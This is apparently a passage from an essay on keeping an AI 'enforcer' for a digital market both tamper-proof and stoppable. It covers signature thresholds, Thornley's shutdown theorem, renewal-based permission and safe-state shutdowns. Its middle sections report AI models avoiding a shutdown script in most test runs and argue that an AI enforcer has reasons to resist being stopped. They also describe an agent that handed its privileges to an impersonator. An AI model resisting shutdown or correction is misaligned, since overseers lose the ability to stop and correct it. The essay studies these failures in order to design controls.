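Corrupt holders can also block a repair by refusing to sign. If each problem affects each holder independently with probability 0.1, the chance of a blocked repair rises to about 5% under the three-key rule and 65% under the five-key rule.

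The powers to amend, repair and stop the enforcer carry different risks, so they can have different thresholds. Five signatures may suit amendments, because the market can usually manage with its old rules for another month. The same threshold for repairs would leave a known bug in place two times in five. Three signatures seem enough for repairs that come with a proof. Two might be enough for a temporary stop, if a wrongful stop does little harm. Neyman's consensus rule requires five signatures for both amendment and shutdown.

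These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent of one another. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the software all five use exposes every key at once. The risk of capture then rises from 0.001% to about 1% under the five-key rule, while under the three-key rule it roughly doubles, to about 1.9%. If the holders were always either all corrupt or all honest, the risk would be 10% whatever the threshold. Similarly, if a war or a network failure always cut off all five holders together, a repair would be blocked 10% of the time under either rule. Compared with independent absences, that is worse for the three-key rule and better for the five-key rule. Choosing holders with different employers, countries and equipment may therefore matter more than requiring another signature.

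### Tamper-proof but stoppable

An off switch meant for the founders could also help robbers. A seller who could stop the enforcer, for example, might then take the buyer's coins. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof therefore conflicts with keeping the enforcer stoppable. The usual answer, allowing only authorised people to stop it, does not guarantee that they will be able to, because an enforcer strong enough to resist everyone else can also resist them.

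An AI enforcer might have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose its only aim is to prevent theft, and it expects a 1% chance of theft this month if it keeps running and 5% if it stops. If there is an even chance that the founders will stop it, the chance of theft is 3% if it doesn't interfere and 1% if it prevents the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that generalizes this example. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

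Designers could drop that condition and penalise interference. In the example, any penalty worth more than two percentage points in the chance of theft would be enough. But if stopping raised that chance to 50%, the penalty would have to exceed 24.5 points. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty can make resistance wrong in every case, so obeying a stop has to rank above all other goals. Thorstad is less worried because preferences can depend on requests. For example, a dog that would rather eat something disgusting may still drop it when its owner asks.

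Experiments give some support to both views. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Nothing harmful was at stake and the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would resist, but they do show that a stop shouldn't depend on how instructions are worded.

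Perez distinguishes between a language model, which only produces text, and the ordinary program that turns that text into actions. People can stop the program by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. This is probably sufficient for the market, since the host computer can stop running the enforcer.

The opposite failure is an agent that stops for anyone. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes tests in which agents can check a digital signature on a shutdown request before deciding whether to halt. In an enforcer, ordinary code should check the signature and carry out the stop, so that the model has no part in the decision. A valid stop request should give its sender no other power.

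Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The code would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that the people giving the order must be authorised, and that any agents to which a model delegates work must honour shutdown too. The models must not let web pages or other outside content change the core rules. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027, alongside monitoring and other technical controls.

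These terms suit a company's own products. If they were applied to a night watchman, a few authorised employees would control whether the world had any protection. Neyman's terms avoid this by making the watchman resist everyone except the major powers acting together, but then a faulty watchman could keep running because one government refused to sign. An outside control strong enough to overrule the watchman wouldn't solve the problem either, because whoever held it would become the strongest party.

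The founders could instead make the enforcer stop unless key holders regularly renew its permission to run. Missing holders would then cause a stop instead of blocking one. With monthly renewals that need three signatures, and the same 10% chance of absence, the enforcer would have about a 0.9% chance of stopping by accident each month, and about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in ten years. A longer grace period would make accidental stops less likely, but it would also let a dangerous enforcer run for longer.

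### What happens to everyone else

Whether a stop is safe depends on what the other agents can do afterwards. Perez compares an escalator, which people can usually stop at once, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the leak the operators want to prevent. On a railway, one halted train affects the others. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but doesn't specify what that state is. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to resume.

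In the market, it is fairly clear that the safe state is to leave every balance and escrow lock unchanged if the enforcer stops. Rules 1 and 2 still hold because nobody can steal coins from a ledger that accepts no requests. But paid orders remain unsettled, which hurts compliance with Rule 3.

Restarting the enforcer can also cause errors. Suppose the enforcer is down when a lamp arrives on day 29 of a 30-day deadline, and restarts on day 31. If it processes the deadline before the courier's record, the buyer gets both the lamp and a refund. The founders could prevent this by extending every deadline by the length of the stoppage.

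A stop can also affect more than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that the company couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, then restored access in stages. The market would do better with separate switches for new orders, payments and refunds, so that a fault in one doesn't have to halt the others.

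If countries had given up weapons because a night watchman protected them, suddenly stopping it for repairs would favour whoever could rearm or build a rival superintelligence first. A safer shutdown would follow a fixed order, as a chemical plant's does. People would announce the date, restore other defences, check that they work, and only then switch the watchman off. That could take years, and it assumes that the watchman is still reliable enough to keep the peace in the meantime. People would not have that time if they were stopping the watchman because it had turned on them.
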